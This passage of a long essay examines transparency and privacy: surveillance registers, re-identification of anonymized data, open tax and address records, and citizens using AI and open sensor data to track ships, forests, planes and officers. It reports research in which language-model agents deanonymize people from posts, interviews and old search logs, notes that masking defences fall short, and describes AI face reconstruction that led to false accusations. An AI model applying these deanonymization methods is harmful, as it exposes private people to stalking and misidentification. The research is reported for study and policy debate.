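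Publicity does seem to have changed a competitor's contract. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order, and critics objected that the wording left room for surveillance of Americans. A few days later, OpenAI announced additional terms that prohibit intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data. This is a constraint, though perhaps a weak one, because OpenAI published only excerpts of the contract and the public cannot check how the department uses the models on classified networks.

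### Would a list of capabilities help criminals?

Police and welfare agencies often argue that describing a system teaches people how to evade it, and they are sometimes right. If the Border Patrol published the travel patterns that its algorithm flags, smugglers would choose different routes. Fraudsters who knew that only claims above a certain amount trigger an inspection could claim less.

But most of what registers ask for is much less useful to a criminal. Flock already advertises that its software can search for a person by their clothing, so a city that discloses buying it reveals little new. Knowing a face recognition system's error rate doesn't help anyone hide from the camera. In Rotterdam, a welfare cheat who learned that the model gave young women higher scores couldn't have changed her age or sex to lower her own.

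Agencies could therefore publish a system's purpose, the kinds of conclusion it draws and its error rates, while showing exact thresholds and flagged patterns only to an independent auditor. The risk of evasion doesn't justify everything the EU's closed section hides from the public, which includes even a system's name and purpose. The EU also leaves the description of a system's data and operating logic out of the closed section, even though only regulators could read it there.

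### Do registers lead to anything?

The other common objection is that registers create paperwork without consequences. New York's repetitive policies resemble the defensive paperwork that Caputo criticizes, and the blank fields in the federal inventory give readers even less information. Documents leaked from the Chinese supplier Geedge explained how a system works better than any of these registers did.

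The audits that Caputo proposes could help without adding paperwork to each decision. One evaluation of a face recognition model can apply to every search that uses the same version, so the work of oversight grows more slowly than the number of searches. Officials could link to the evaluation from a register entry with little extra effort, and readers could then see how often the system errs.

Even a register with few details can help people who already have a reason to look. Outsiders could use Washington State's register of plate readers to see which agencies had kept their cameras after the 2026 law. The January DHS inventory listed a supplier and showed that ICE had deployed an app with unfinished safeguards. When DHS deleted answers in July, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology could compare the two versions and point out what was missing.

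Whether anyone has to respond to a disclosure depends on who can stop the system. Oakland's council can refuse to approve a technology if the police description is inadequate, while New York's can only complain or change the law. OMB's rule requiring agencies to stop using non-compliant tools looked stronger than either council's power, but agencies decide for themselves which tools are high-impact and can waive the standards. An outside body with the power to suspend any tool whose safeguards are still "in-progress" could have acted on Mobile Fortify's entry the day it appeared.

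## Who is harmed when personal records are open to all?

A register entry about a face recognition app identifies almost none of the people the app has scanned. Records about individuals are riskier to release, so agencies usually remove the names first. This often fails to hide whom a record describes, because someone who already knows a little about a person can use that knowledge to pick out their record. This is called re-identification.

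In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues used the phone records of 1.5 million people to measure how much an outsider would need to know to single someone out. Each entry gave a time and a rough location but no name. They found that four randomly chosen entries were enough for 95% of people (described in Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021, *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*).

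Four entries are enough to identify someone because each one rules out most of the people who matched the earlier ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in 100 is near a given phone antenna in a given hour. In a dataset of a million people, about 10,000 others would match the first entry, 100 would match the first two, and one would match all three. Adding a fourth would leave only the right person 99 times out of 100. Real movements overlap more than this, since neighbours may also work in the same district, but the number of matches still shrinks quickly.

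Some researchers replied that people are much harder to single out in larger datasets. One estimated that only 1% of people would be unique in a dataset of about 20 million. Farzanehfar and colleagues tested the method behind that estimate on a million phone users. It predicted that two entries would single out 30% of them, but the true figure was about 70%. Using their own model, they estimate that four entries would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million, although the minimum they could prove was 22%.

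To put a name to a unique record in a dataset, a searcher needs to know from another source a few times and places where the person has been. A colleague, a neighbour or a former partner can easily know these.

### New York's taxis

In March 2014, New York's Taxi and Limousine Commission tweeted a chart of when its yellow taxis were on the road. Chris Whong, an open data advocate, asked whether the data was available, according to Gotham Gazette's *TLC's Unintended Taxicab Confession*. He filed a freedom of information request and received the times, places and fares of more than 173 million trips.

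The commission had replaced each taxi number and driver's licence number with a code from a hash function, which always turns the same input into the same code and is hard to reverse. But the numbers follow fixed formats, so only about 22 million were possible. Vijay Pandurangan, a software engineer, computed the code for every one in less than two minutes and decoded the whole dataset within an hour. Public lists matched licence numbers to names, so anyone could work out a driver's income and perhaps where the driver lived.

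Random codes would have prevented this, but they wouldn't have protected passengers. Paparazzi photographs often show a taxi's number, and *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* notes that people could use the photographs to track celebrities in the data. Another researcher, Anthony Tockar, looked at late-night trips from outside a strip club and traced one likely customer from the address where the taxi stopped, without needing a taxi number. The commission now publishes the zones where each trip began and ended instead of exact coordinates.

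The codes did help expose an error in the data. Pandurangan first looked into them because a Reddit user had noticed that one driver had an implausible amount of business. Nobody could have spotted this if each trip had carried a different code. Consistent codes for cars in police search logs would involve the same trade-off, though with less risk to drivers.

### What language models can work out

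Re-identification used to take expertise or hours of searching, which protected most people. Language models have made it much easier. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes software that used GPT-4 to analyze the posts of about 95 Reddit users and inferred an average of 86 personal details about each. Accuracy ranged from 85% at the lowest confidence level to 100% at the top two. These figures measure agreement with human readers' judgments, which could also be wrong.

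Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether models could name people from their online posts. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent with web search a summary of each user's posts. The agent correctly named 226 of them, or 67%, and wrongly named 25. Running the agent cost between $1 and $4 per user, for work that could take a human investigator hours.

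In a second test, the researchers started with 987 people's LinkedIn profiles and looked for their accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When they limited the system to matches likely enough to be right 99% of the time, it found 45% of the accounts. An older statistical method found 0.1%.

These results probably overstate the danger to careful people, because the people tested had never tried to hide. People who post little are also harder to find. When Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit users across film forums, they identified 48% of those who had mentioned at least ten of the same films in both places, but only 3% of those with one film in common.

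Every person in the LinkedIn test also had an account to find. At the rates above, 1,000 searches would give about 450 correct answers and five wrong ones. If only 100 of the 1,000 people had an account and the number of wrong answers stayed at five, the searches would give about 45 correct answers, and one answer in ten would identify the wrong person.

### Data already published as anonymous

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing identifying details. By January, Li had used widely available models to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific scientific works, which in some cases identified the scientist (*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, 2026). Lermen and colleagues believe they correctly identified nine of 33. Scientists are unusually easy to identify because they describe projects they have also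 published. Wen and Li checked all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%, although they had no answer key to confirm them (*AgentDoxx*, 2026).

AI can identify people in old data that was published without names. In 2006 the internet company AOL published its users' search histories with numbers in place of names. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, selected 40 histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, excluding any in which users had searched for their own names. An AI agent identified ten people whom the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Anyone who repeats this could attach a name to 20-year-old searches about illness, debt or family trouble, and AOL can't recall the files.

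Ko and colleagues also tested models on film ratings released by Netflix. Given only two approximate ratings by one person, GPT-5 picked the right record out of 1,000 in 79% of cases, compared with 56% to 60% for an algorithm that specialists designed for the task. Another model, Claude 4.5, was right in 53% of cases. The main change is that the person doing the matching no longer needs to be a specialist.

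Removing names gives limited protection against such models. Wen and Li generated 822 interviews based on real people who had identified themselves on Reddit, and the best models named 47% to 48% of them. They then tested several defences on 143 interviews that at least one model had solved. The table gives the average for 12 model set-ups.

| Defence | Interviews correctly identified |
|---|---|
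| None | 75% |
| Software masks names | 62% |
| Software masks names and rewords the text | 46% |
| False details replace the identifying ones | 34% |
| Model receives instructions to protect privacy | 22% |

Even with names masked, at least one model identified the person in 85% of the interviews. The privacy instructions had the largest effect, but someone who wants to find a person can leave them out. Two of the five best set-ups used open-weight models, which anyone can run without the developer's safeguards. Wen and Li stress that their figures aren't estimates for the general population, because everyone in the test had left personal details on the public internet.

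The models could also harm people who had nothing to do with the interviews. When the right name appeared in the search results but a model chose somebody else, it named a specific wrong person 82% of the time.

The reasons officers type into police search logs could also identify people. An entry about a nurse who left her husband in March could identify her in a small town, even if a clerk had blacked out her name and license plate.

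### Norway's tax lists

Some countries publish personal records with names included. Norway has long let the public see what each taxpayer earns, owns and pays in tax. For most of that time people had to consult a paper list, but in 2001 the records became available online, where anyone with internet access could search for a name.

Online access to tax records seems to have reduced tax evasion. *Taxes on the Internet* (Bø, Slemrod and Thoresen, 2015) compares areas where printed catalogues had already made the records widely available with areas where the internet changed access much more. Business owners' reported income rose by about 3% more in the second group. Business owners have more opportunity to hide income than employees, and some may have worried that neighbours would compare their declared income with their house.

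Publishing the lists also had a downside. *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (Perez-Truglia, 2020) used surveys from 1985 to 2013 and found that greater transparency widened the happiness gap between richer and poorer Norwegians by 29% and the life satisfaction gap by 21%. Richer people may have become happier while poorer people became less happy, so the result doesn't show that Norwegians became less happy on average. The paper's appendix mentions an anecdote about children whose classmates bullied them after finding out online that their parents were poor.

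At first people could search Norway's tax lists without the other person knowing. In 2014 Norway began showing taxpayers who had looked them up, and searches fell from about 16.5 million a year to about 2 million. The lists were still open, so most of the earlier searches were probably ones people would have been embarrassed to admit. The diners in Brin's example likewise avoid staring when others can catch them.

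The notices may also have discouraged some useful searches, such as those by workers comparing their pay with a colleague's. Bø and colleagues studied the period before the notices, so their result can't show whether the lists deter evasion as much now that far fewer people search them.

### Sweden's search sites

In Sweden anyone can request public documents from the authorities, and commercial websites compile the results. Searching a name on these sites shows the person's address, age, phone number and household. Schjødt's *Sweden's constitution under review due to privacy concerns* explains that a website with a "certificate of publication" gets constitutional protection equivalent to print media's. For years this largely kept EU privacy law from applying to these sites. The law firm adds that individuals, employers and journalists commonly use them to avoid contacting several authorities.

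Supporters' argument that openness helps people scrutinize the powerful mainly justifies opening politicians' finances, but Sweden's online income search sites cover nearly every adult. When Sweden was preparing to curb these searches in 2010, a newspaper reported that journalists would find it harder to investigate politicians' finances. Thomas Bodström, a former justice minister, called the proposal a "breeding ground for corruption", according to The Local's *Curb on online income snoopers moves closer* (2010).

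Swedish police have warned that gangs use the sites to find the homes of rivals and their relatives, and that fraudsters use them to pick out elderly people. It is hard to tell how many attacks the sites made possible, because an attacker who already has a name could often get the address by asking an authority. The sites probably matter more for fraud, because a fraudster needs a long list of likely victims and would struggle to get one from officials without attracting notice.

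Sweden has moved slowly to limit the sites. In February 2025 its Supreme Court allowed courts to attach conditions that stop companies requesting criminal judgments in bulk from making the names searchable. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) notes that constitutional protection may no longer always take precedence over EU privacy law. *Personuppgifter och mediegrundlagarna* (2024), the report of a Swedish government inquiry, proposed constitutional amendments that would affect the sites.

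Sweden's parliament must pass any constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between, as the Riksdag's *Vilande grundlagsändringar 2026* (2026) explains. An amendment first approved before the September 2026 election would therefore still need the new parliament's vote. In the 2025–26 session, parliament's constitutional committee (Konstitutionsutskottet) recommended rejecting a set of members' proposals, including some on personal data and search services, according to its *Tryck- och yttrandefrihet, massmediefrågor*.

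### The Minnesota shootings

Early on 14 June 2025, Vance Boelter went to the homes of Minnesota legislators dressed as a police officer. He shot and wounded Senator John Hoffman and his wife, Yvette, then killed Representative Melissa Hortman and her husband, Mark. He also visited two other legislators' homes that night. He later pleaded guilty and admitted that he had spent months identifying and stalking his targets. In July 2026 a judge sentenced him to two life terms plus 40 years (Schmidt and Lauer, 2026, *Man who killed Minnesota lawmaker sentenced to life*).

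Investigators found notebooks in the suspect's car with the names of more than 45 state and federal officials, including Hortman, whose home address was written beside her name, according to 404 Media's *The People Search Sites in the Suspected Minnesota Killer's Notebook*. One notebook listed 11 people-search sites, which sell or give away addresses, phone numbers and relatives' names. These sites are a type of data broker, a business that collects and sells personal information.

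It is less clear whether Boelter found the addresses on those sites. EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, says court documents show he did. But the FBI affidavit quoted by The Record, a cybersecurity news site, says only that his preparations included "identifying several websites" where users can look people up. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Boelter Pleaded Guilty for His Role in the Stalking and Murder* says he used the internet to plan the attacks but names no site.

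The man who shot Minnesota lawmakers may not have needed a data broker to find their homes. The Minnesota Legislature had posted members' home addresses on its website for years and took them down only after the shootings, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *How did shooter find Minnesota lawmakers' homes?* (2025). Many legislators had chosen to disclose their addresses to prove that they lived in their districts. Voters have a good reason to check this, but an election official could confirm residency without publishing the address.

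Hoffman told the court that since the attacks his family has stopped receiving mail at home and has installed solid steel doors. Yvette Hoffman said she had been too traumatized to work.

### Who can hide?

The law protects some officials' home addresses better than others'. A 2024 Minnesota law made the home addresses of judges and court staff private, along with the names of their spouses and children, after many had reported stalking and death threats. A federal law protects federal judges similarly. No such law covered Minnesota's legislators when Boelter attacked them.

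Stalking victims without public jobs have faced the same danger for much longer. Sullivan's *Minnesota assassin used data brokers as a deadly weapon* recounts how a man killed Amy Boyer, a young woman in New Hampshire, in 1999 after tracing her through a data broker. Most US states now give people who have fled abuse a substitute address to use in public records. This helps with later records, but brokers may keep whatever they copied before.

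Wealthy people can buy a house through a trust or company, hire guards, or pay a firm to remove their details from the internet. Removal services can be cheap, but they are unreliable. When Consumer Reports tested seven of them in 2024, the best two removed about two-thirds of listings within four months, and one of those cost only $20 a year. Money matters more when someone needs to move house quickly, because many stalking victims can't afford to.

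There is much less evidence about migrants and witnesses, but the risks are easy to see. Washington State's ban on using police license plate readers for immigration enforcement would protect migrants much less if the raw captures were public, because immigration agents could download them too. A witness whose plate appears in an unredacted police search log may not know the record exists.

Exposing drivers' movements would do little to restrain officials, since those movements reveal little about the police. A policy of opening all records could harm a stalking victim far more than a police chief, even if it applied equally to both.

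### Do states and brokers hold the data anyway?

Defenders of open records often argue that closing them achieves little because governments and data brokers already have the information. After the shootings, Don Gemberling of the Minnesota Coalition on Government Information said that removing addresses from government websites "wouldn't change a thing", since people would turn to private companies. Senator Jim Abeler, who had lived in the same house for 40 years, also thought it was too late to hide his address.

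They are probably right about Abeler, but not about someone who has just moved. When a woman leaves a violent partner, brokers don't have her new address until a new record reveals it. The Minnesota Star Tribune notes that people-search sites typically compile information that was public at some point, so open records are one way brokers keep their files up to date.

The reply also assumes that anyone who wants the data will go to the trouble of getting it. Norway's lists stayed open, yet searches fell by nearly 90% once they were no longer anonymous. A small obstacle can therefore prevent a lot of snooping, but it would be much less likely to stop someone like Boelter, who was willing to prepare for months.

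The reply is partly true for license plates. Private companies already collect plate sightings from cameras on vehicles such as repossession agents' cars, and sell them to lenders, insurers and investigators. But these companies can ask buyers who they are and cut off those who abuse the data. A city that published its plate sightings couldn't control what people did with their copies. Governments aren't a single holder either, as the example of immigration agents shows. And a stalker usually can't search a police database just because the police can.

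If brokers are the main danger, that is a reason to regulate them too. Since August 2026, California has required registered data brokers to act on deletion requests that residents make through a single state website. But the rule exempts information from public records, so brokers can keep selling an address that appears in an open government file even after the resident has asked all of them to delete it.

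## Can citizens use AI and open sensor data to watch states and firms?

Opening files about ordinary people can give a stalker someone's home address, but a lot of sensor data shows ships, forests and aircraft instead. Satellites photograph land and sea, ships and planes broadcast their positions, and anyone can get much of this data for free. Few outsiders could use it when people had to look through the images by hand. Machine learning now lets non-profit groups, newsrooms and volunteers analyse it themselves, often without asking the people they watch for records.

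### Ships that don't broadcast

Many large ships carry an automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcasts their identity and position to help prevent collisions. Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit that began as a partnership between Google and two conservation groups, uses these signals to publish maps of fishing. But countries have different rules on which vessels must carry AIS, and a captain can switch it off or make it broadcast a false position.

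In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) looked for ships missing from public tracking data. They used images from two European satellites with radar, which works at night and through cloud. One neural network detected objects on the water and estimated their length, another separated oil platforms and wind turbines from other structures, and a third classified vessels as fishing or non-fishing. The researchers then compared the vessels with 53 billion positions from AIS, the system ships use to broadcast their location, and classed those without a matching broadcast as "not publicly tracked".

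Between 2017 and 2021, 72% to 76% of industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked, compared with 21% to 30% of other vessels. Radar images showed about 63,300 vessels at any given moment, a little under half of them fishing vessels. That means roughly 21,000 fishing vessels were untracked at any given moment. Based only on AIS, the tracking signals that ships broadcast, Europe and Asia appeared to do similar amounts of fishing, but radar showed that 70% of fishing vessels were in Asia. The world's densest fishing was off the west coast of the Korean Peninsula, and it peaked each May, when China bans fishing in its own waters.

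An untracked ship isn't necessarily breaking the law. Many ships aren't required to broadcast their position, and satellites pick up AIS signals poorly in some crowded waters. The radar also misses most boats shorter than 15 metres. David Kroodsma, one of the researchers, said that this kind of monitoring was previously available only to those who could pay for it (Global Fishing Watch, 2024).

A radar detection gives a ship's position and length but not its name, so someone usually has to go out and identify it. In July 2026 Global Fishing Watch helped Gabon's government plan a patrol with the campaign group Sea Shepherd. The patrol went straight to a fleet of five trawlers and caught three fishing without valid licences, according to FiskerForum's *Satellite intelligence leads to illegal trawler arrests* (2026). One crew was trying to throw its net overboard. The owner has since settled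 with the government.

In January 2025, Panama's fisheries authority noticed 14 vessels apparently fishing in a marine sanctuary and asked Global Fishing Watch to interpret their tracks. The authority fined several of them and suspended licences, though some cases are still under appeal. Global Fishing Watch's *From Detection to Deterrence* reports that illegal activity there has since fallen, but gives no figures. The tracks came from Panama's own monitoring system, so the government used outside experts to read data it already had.

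The same kind of evidence does not always lead to punishment. The vessel Red Rooster III apparently switched off its AIS near a Mexican marine reserve, and Global Fishing Watch gave the reserve's managers the vessel's history. Global Fishing Watch notes that Mexico has never punished the vessel, despite its years of visits to the area.

Global Fishing Watch says it helped bring about more than 400 actions against vessels in 2025 (*In landmark year for ocean transparency*). It is harder to tell whether illegal fishing has declined. Nearly six years after the platform's launch, Devex called its results mixed and found no clear sign of a decline.

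Satellite data can at least show where vessels seem to obey fishing bans. Raynor, Orofino and colleagues (2025), in *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas*, found one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometres in areas that ban industrial fishing, a ninth of the density in unprotected national waters. Part of the difference may come from where governments put these areas. The University of Montpellier's *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored* (2025) argues that protected areas should cover waters under pressure from fishing, not just waters that few boats use.

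### When forest alerts work

Researchers have better evidence from land on whether public satellite data changes behaviour. Free online services compare satellite images over time and send alerts when trees disappear. *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring* (Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen, 2021) reports a test of these alerts in 76 indigenous communities in the Peruvian Amazon. Organizers chose 39 of them for the programme by public lottery. Each chosen community picked three residents, who received monthly alerts, training, a smartphone app and pay for patrolling. The community then decided whether to confront the people clearing its forest or call the authorities.

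| Communities and period | Effect on forest loss per community | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All, first year | −8.4 hectares | −19.4 to +2.6 |
| All, second year | −3.3 hectares | −13.6 to +7.0 |
| Half at higher risk, first year | −22.0 hectares | −46.3 to +2.3 |

The first-year estimate is a 52% reduction compared with communities outside the programme, but all three intervals include zero, so chance could explain the results. The Rainforest Foundation, whose American branch ran the programme, publicized reductions of 52% in the first year and 21% in the second. When the Peruvian results are pooled with those of five similar trials elsewhere, the average effect is smaller but very unlikely to be due to chance.

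The effect may have faded in the second year because a government campaign against coca growing reduced clearing in communities without the programme. Slough and colleagues also found that residents became less willing to contribute to patrols, apparently because they saw forest protection as the monitors' job. The trial can't show what the alerts would have achieved without the training and pay.

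Fanny Moffette and colleagues studied a similar alert system across 22 tropical countries. Making the alerts available had no measurable effect alone. But in African forests where someone had subscribed to them, the probability of forest loss was 18% below its 2011–2016 average, which saved about 495 square kilometres a year, according to the University of Maryland. The researchers found no robust effect in Asia or South America. Moffette told NASA that countries such as Indonesia and Peru already had monitoring systems, while Colombia and Venezuela were going through political unrest. The study wasn't randomized, so people may have subscribed in places where protection was already improving.

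Alerts seem to work best when people learn something new from them and can act on it. Brazil began publishing its satellite data on deforestation in the early 2000s, but it also gave its inspectors more money and staff. Notices of violations rose by 36%, the average fine tripled, and deforestation fell by 18%, according to *Lessons from the historical dynamics of environmental law enforcement*. It is hard to say how much of that fall came from publishing the data.

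### Finding the government's planes

Fishing and forest data mostly helps governments police private offenders, but outsiders can use flight data to watch governments. Most aircraft broadcast their position, and websites such as Flightradar24 combine signals from thousands of receivers, many of them run by hobbyists at home.

In 2017 BuzzFeed News used this data to look for surveillance planes. The FBI registers its planes to fictitious companies, as CJR's *How BuzzFeed News revealed hidden spy planes in US airspace* (2017) explains, so reporters couldn't find them by searching for the owner's name. But surveillance planes fly differently from planes travelling to a destination, so the reporters described each plane by features such as speed, altitude, flight time and how tightly it turned. They trained a model on nearly 100 known government surveillance planes and 500 randomly chosen aircraft,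 then used it to score about 20,000 others by how closely they resembled the known surveillance planes.

BuzzFeed's AI search for spy planes found border patrol aircraft with disguised registrations and a plane that the US Marshals used to hunt drug cartels in Mexico. It also found a Navy contractor circling over the San Francisco Bay Area, ostensibly for research on porpoises, according to R-bloggers' *Buzzfeed trains an AI to find spy planes*. The search also flagged some skydiving planes, because they circle over a small area too. The reporters therefore treated each result as a lead and checked it against other records.

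BuzzFeed's method is much like the one the US Border Patrol uses to flag drivers whose routes look suspicious, but its mistakes do far less harm. A wrongly suspected skydiving company might get a call from a reporter, while a wrongly suspected driver might be held at the roadside. The public learned from BuzzFeed's stories about flights that agencies had hidden, but the stories don't seem to have led to new limits on the flights.

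### Following deportation flights

By 2026, the best-known public tracking of government flights concerned deportations. Tom Cartwright tracked tens of thousands of ICE flights from 2020 until July 2025, when the advocacy group Human Rights First took over the project. The group says it checks aviation data against public records, media reports and information from attorneys (Human Rights First, 2026). Researchers at the University of Washington had earlier obtained ICE's own flight database through a freedom of information request, but flight tracking provides information within hours.

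From 20 January 2025 to 20 January 2026, Human Rights First counted 2,253 deportation flights to 79 countries, 46% more flights than in the previous year. It also counted 9,066 flights that moved detainees within the United States, more than double the previous year's number. Tracking hasn't reduced the number of flights. The group's *ICE Flight Monitor* (2026) reports 245 deportation flights in April 2026, compared with 126 a year earlier.

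Open sensor data has helped people challenge particular states and firms. In March 2025, federal judge James Boasberg ordered the government to turn back planes carrying Venezuelans to El Salvador. The ACLU used public flight data to argue that two planes were still in the air when he gave the order. In April, when the men were already in a Salvadoran prison, Boasberg found probable cause to hold officials in contempt, and the government appealed.

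Flight data also can't show how many people are on board. In Minneapolis, a software developer named Benson often leaves work at an hour or two's notice to count detainees as they board. Michigan Public's *Minneapolis now has daily deportation flights. One man has been documenting them* (2026) reports his estimate that 2,339 people left Minnesota this way in January. Savi Arvey, who runs the Human Rights First project, said her team couldn't track those numbers.

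Airlines have begun to make the flights harder to follow. Activists told the Associated Press that some use false call signs and block their aircraft's tail numbers from public tracking websites, according to Latin Times. A US government programme lets operators block their planes from sites that use the government's data feed. Sites that rely only on volunteers' receivers don't have to comply, so people can still track many blocked planes there.

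### A map of the cameras

Volunteers have also mapped the cameras that watch the public. Software engineer Will Freeman started DeFlock in 2024 after noticing Flock's license plate readers on a drive across the country, according to the Washington Examiner's *DeFlock started from one man’s curiosity* (2026). Anyone who spots a plate reader can add it to OpenStreetMap, a free world map that volunteers edit, and DeFlock displays the reported locations.

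The map showed more than 76,000 plate readers in February 2026. By 20 August it showed 133,607, 82% of them Flock's, according to SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US* (2026). The increase partly reflects new volunteers finding older cameras, so it doesn't show how fast police are installing new ones. The count is probably still too low, and Flock and its competitors don't publish their own counts.

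Some laws, such as one in Kansas, exempt camera locations from records requests, but DeFlock can still map cameras beside public roads because anyone who drives past can see them. Flock sent Freeman a cease-and-desist letter in early 2025, but the map stayed online. Blaze Media's *License plate readers or surveillance* reports that the company has also said it and its police customers are under "coordinated attack" by activists.

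DeFlock's map could help a car thief plan a route, though the thief could also look for the cameras in person. The map contains no data about drivers, so it is safer to publish than anything the cameras record, but it doesn't show residents who searches those records. Its main use is probably political, because people can see how many cameras their town has before they ask their council about them. By August 2026, plate readers had become an issue in the midterm elections. DeFlock may have contributed to the wave of cancelled Flock contracts, but so did the search logs and fear of immigration enforcement.

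### Naming officers from their faces

Some activists have used face recognition to identify police and immigration officers. Its reliability depends heavily on how many faces the software searches. In 2025 the artist Kyle McDonald launched a website that compares a photograph of a Los Angeles police officer with more than 9,000 official headshots. The city had released the headshots under public records law, mistakenly including those of officers who worked undercover. It had sued to get them back but settled in 2024.

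ICE officers are harder to identify because many wear masks and there is no public set of headshots. Dominick Skinner, an activist in the Netherlands, runs the ICE List project, which uses AI to guess what the hidden part of a face looks like. At least 35% of the face must be visible. Volunteers then look for similar faces with search tools such as PimEyes, which finds photographs of a person across the web, according to Biometric Update. Politico reported that ICE List had published the names of more than 100 ICE employees by late 2025. According to Techdirt's *Activists Are Using AI To ‘Identify’ ICE Officers*, Skinner said that AI had helped identify at least 20 of them.

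A search of the whole web produces many more false matches than a search of a small set of photographs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software wrongly matches one unrelated face in 100,000. A search of 9,000 headshots would give a false match about one time in eleven, while a search of a billion web photographs would give about 10,000 every time. Volunteers can discard most of them, but they are comparing the photographs with a face that software partly made up.

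In January 2026, people online used AI to "unmask" the ICE officer who had shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. They linked the invented face to the name Steve Grove, and strangers accused two men of that name, including the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. Neither was involved in the shooting. Journalists identified the officer as Jonathan Ross through court records of an earlier incident.

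There is no well-documented case of an officer being disciplined or prosecuted because ICE List identified them with AI. A name can help someone sue or file a complaint, but a court can also order an agency to identify an officer without making the name public. An ICE spokesperson told Politico that masks are "for safety, not secrecy" and that the listings threaten officers' lives. The danger is real, though face recognition isn't the only cause. In September 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged three women who allegedly followed an ICE officer home and posted the address online.

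The government can also identify the people watching it, with much better data. Observers of ICE operations reported that officers photographed their faces and license plates and often knew their names and where they lived, according to NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026). In June 2026 the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, acknowledged using face recognition on protesters. ICE's Mobile Fortify app searches official records, while Skinner's volunteers get a list of web pages. This fits Schneier's point that the same technology is more useful to those who already have power.

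### How governments and platforms responded

American officials have put most of their pressure on apps that report where officers are, which don't need face recognition. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of ICE officers, after the attorney general demanded it. Google removed a similar app, and Apple also took down Eyes Up, which stored videos of immigration arrests as possible evidence. Live sightings could plausibly help someone ambush an officer, but that is a poor reason to remove an archive of past arrests. In January 2026 Meta blocked links to ICE List on its social networks.

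Some lawmakers want to punish people who name officers. A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would make it a crime to publish a federal officer's name with intent to obstruct an investigation or immigration operation. France's parliament voted in 2021 to ban maliciously helping to identify police during operations, but the constitutional court struck the provision down as too vague.

California took the opposite approach. In September 2025 it passed laws that ban most officers from wearing masks on duty and require them to show identification. In February 2026 a federal judge blocked the mask ban for federal officers. If uniforms showed a name or badge number, people would have much less reason to guess who officers are from their faces.

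### Who can cut off the data

Citizens who rely on someone else's satellites or websites can lose access suddenly. On 4 April 2026 the American satellite company Planet Labs said it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict region at the US government's request (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). The company told customers by email that the government had asked all satellite image providers to withhold such images "voluntarily", and that it expected the policy to last until the war ended, the Free Press Journal reports.

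Delaying the release of recent images has an obvious military purpose, because they could help an army choose targets or check whether its missiles had hit them. But an indefinite restriction prevents scrutiny of strikes long after the images have lost most of their military value. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* (2026) notes that news organizations had few other ways to verify strikes and assess damage. The US government, which had requested the restriction, was fighting in the war and so was one of the parties under scrutiny.

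Public satellites offer a partial alternative. Europe's Sentinel satellites publish their images for free, but the images are too coarse to show much of the damage to a single building. One of the two Sentinel radar satellites that Paolo and colleagues used stopped working in December 2021, which increased the usual wait between passes from about six days to twelve. Global Fishing Watch has since added images from Planet, according to its *Message from the CEO*. These improve its view of coastal waters but make it more dependent on a company that has withheld images at a government's request.

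Governments can also withdraw data they chose to share. In 2017 Indonesia became the first country to give Global Fishing Watch its own vessel tracking data, but critics warned that opening it to anyone with a computer could be "counterproductive", according to Mongabay (2017). Indonesia stopped sharing the data in 2020, Global Fishing Watch told Devex. Some governments also restrict AIS signals received by stations on their coasts, according to Paolo and colleagues.

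Volunteers have more control over data they collect themselves, but they often depend on a website to combine it. In 2023 an aviation data company bought ADS-B Exchange, a flight-tracking site known for refusing to hide aircraft. Some volunteers disconnected their receivers because they feared the site would start charging or censoring. DeFlock faces less of this risk because its data is in OpenStreetMap, whose licence lets anyone copy and republish it.

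A 2024 US law lets private aircraft owners ask the government to hide their names and addresses in its public registry. This protects owners from people who might follow them home, but it could also make it harder to find out who is behind a suspicious plane.

### Why streets are different

Data about ships and forests exposes few private people, partly because it isn't detailed enough to show them. Each forest alert in the Peruvian trial covered a square 30 metres across, and Sentinel's radar usually can't detect a small family fishing boat, let alone the people on it. Industrial vessels and cargo planes also mostly belong to businesses or governments, and they broadcast their positions for safety. A street camera, by contrast, can't record the few people anyone has a reason to watch without recording everyone else who passes.

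Monitoring can still put some people at risk, including both those being tracked and those doing the tracking. A private jet's movements can reveal where its owner is, which is why Elon Musk objected to a student's account that posted his plane's location. Forest monitors can face danger from the people they report. In Peru, programme staff couldn't safely reach two of the chosen communities because of illegal activity nearby. A log of deportation flights is much safer for the people on board because it records the plane's route without naming them.

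Face search tools can themselves create a risk. DeFlock can map cameras without storing data on passers-by, and McDonald's website needs only police headshots. But PimEyes can find an ICE officer's old photographs only because it has indexed the faces of huge numbers of other people, and a stalker can use it just as easily to identify a stranger on a train.

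## Can access be designed to expose the watchers and protect the watched?

A street camera records everyone who passes, but whoever releases the records can decide how much detail to include and who may see it. A police department could publish only totals, or let an inspector read every search with names attached. More detail helps catch more kinds of abuse, but it also puts more drivers at risk if the records reach the wrong people.

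### Totals with statistical noise

Totals reveal the least, though small totals can still expose someone. If a village police force reports that it searched for one car last month because of an abortion, the neighbours may be able to guess whose car it was.

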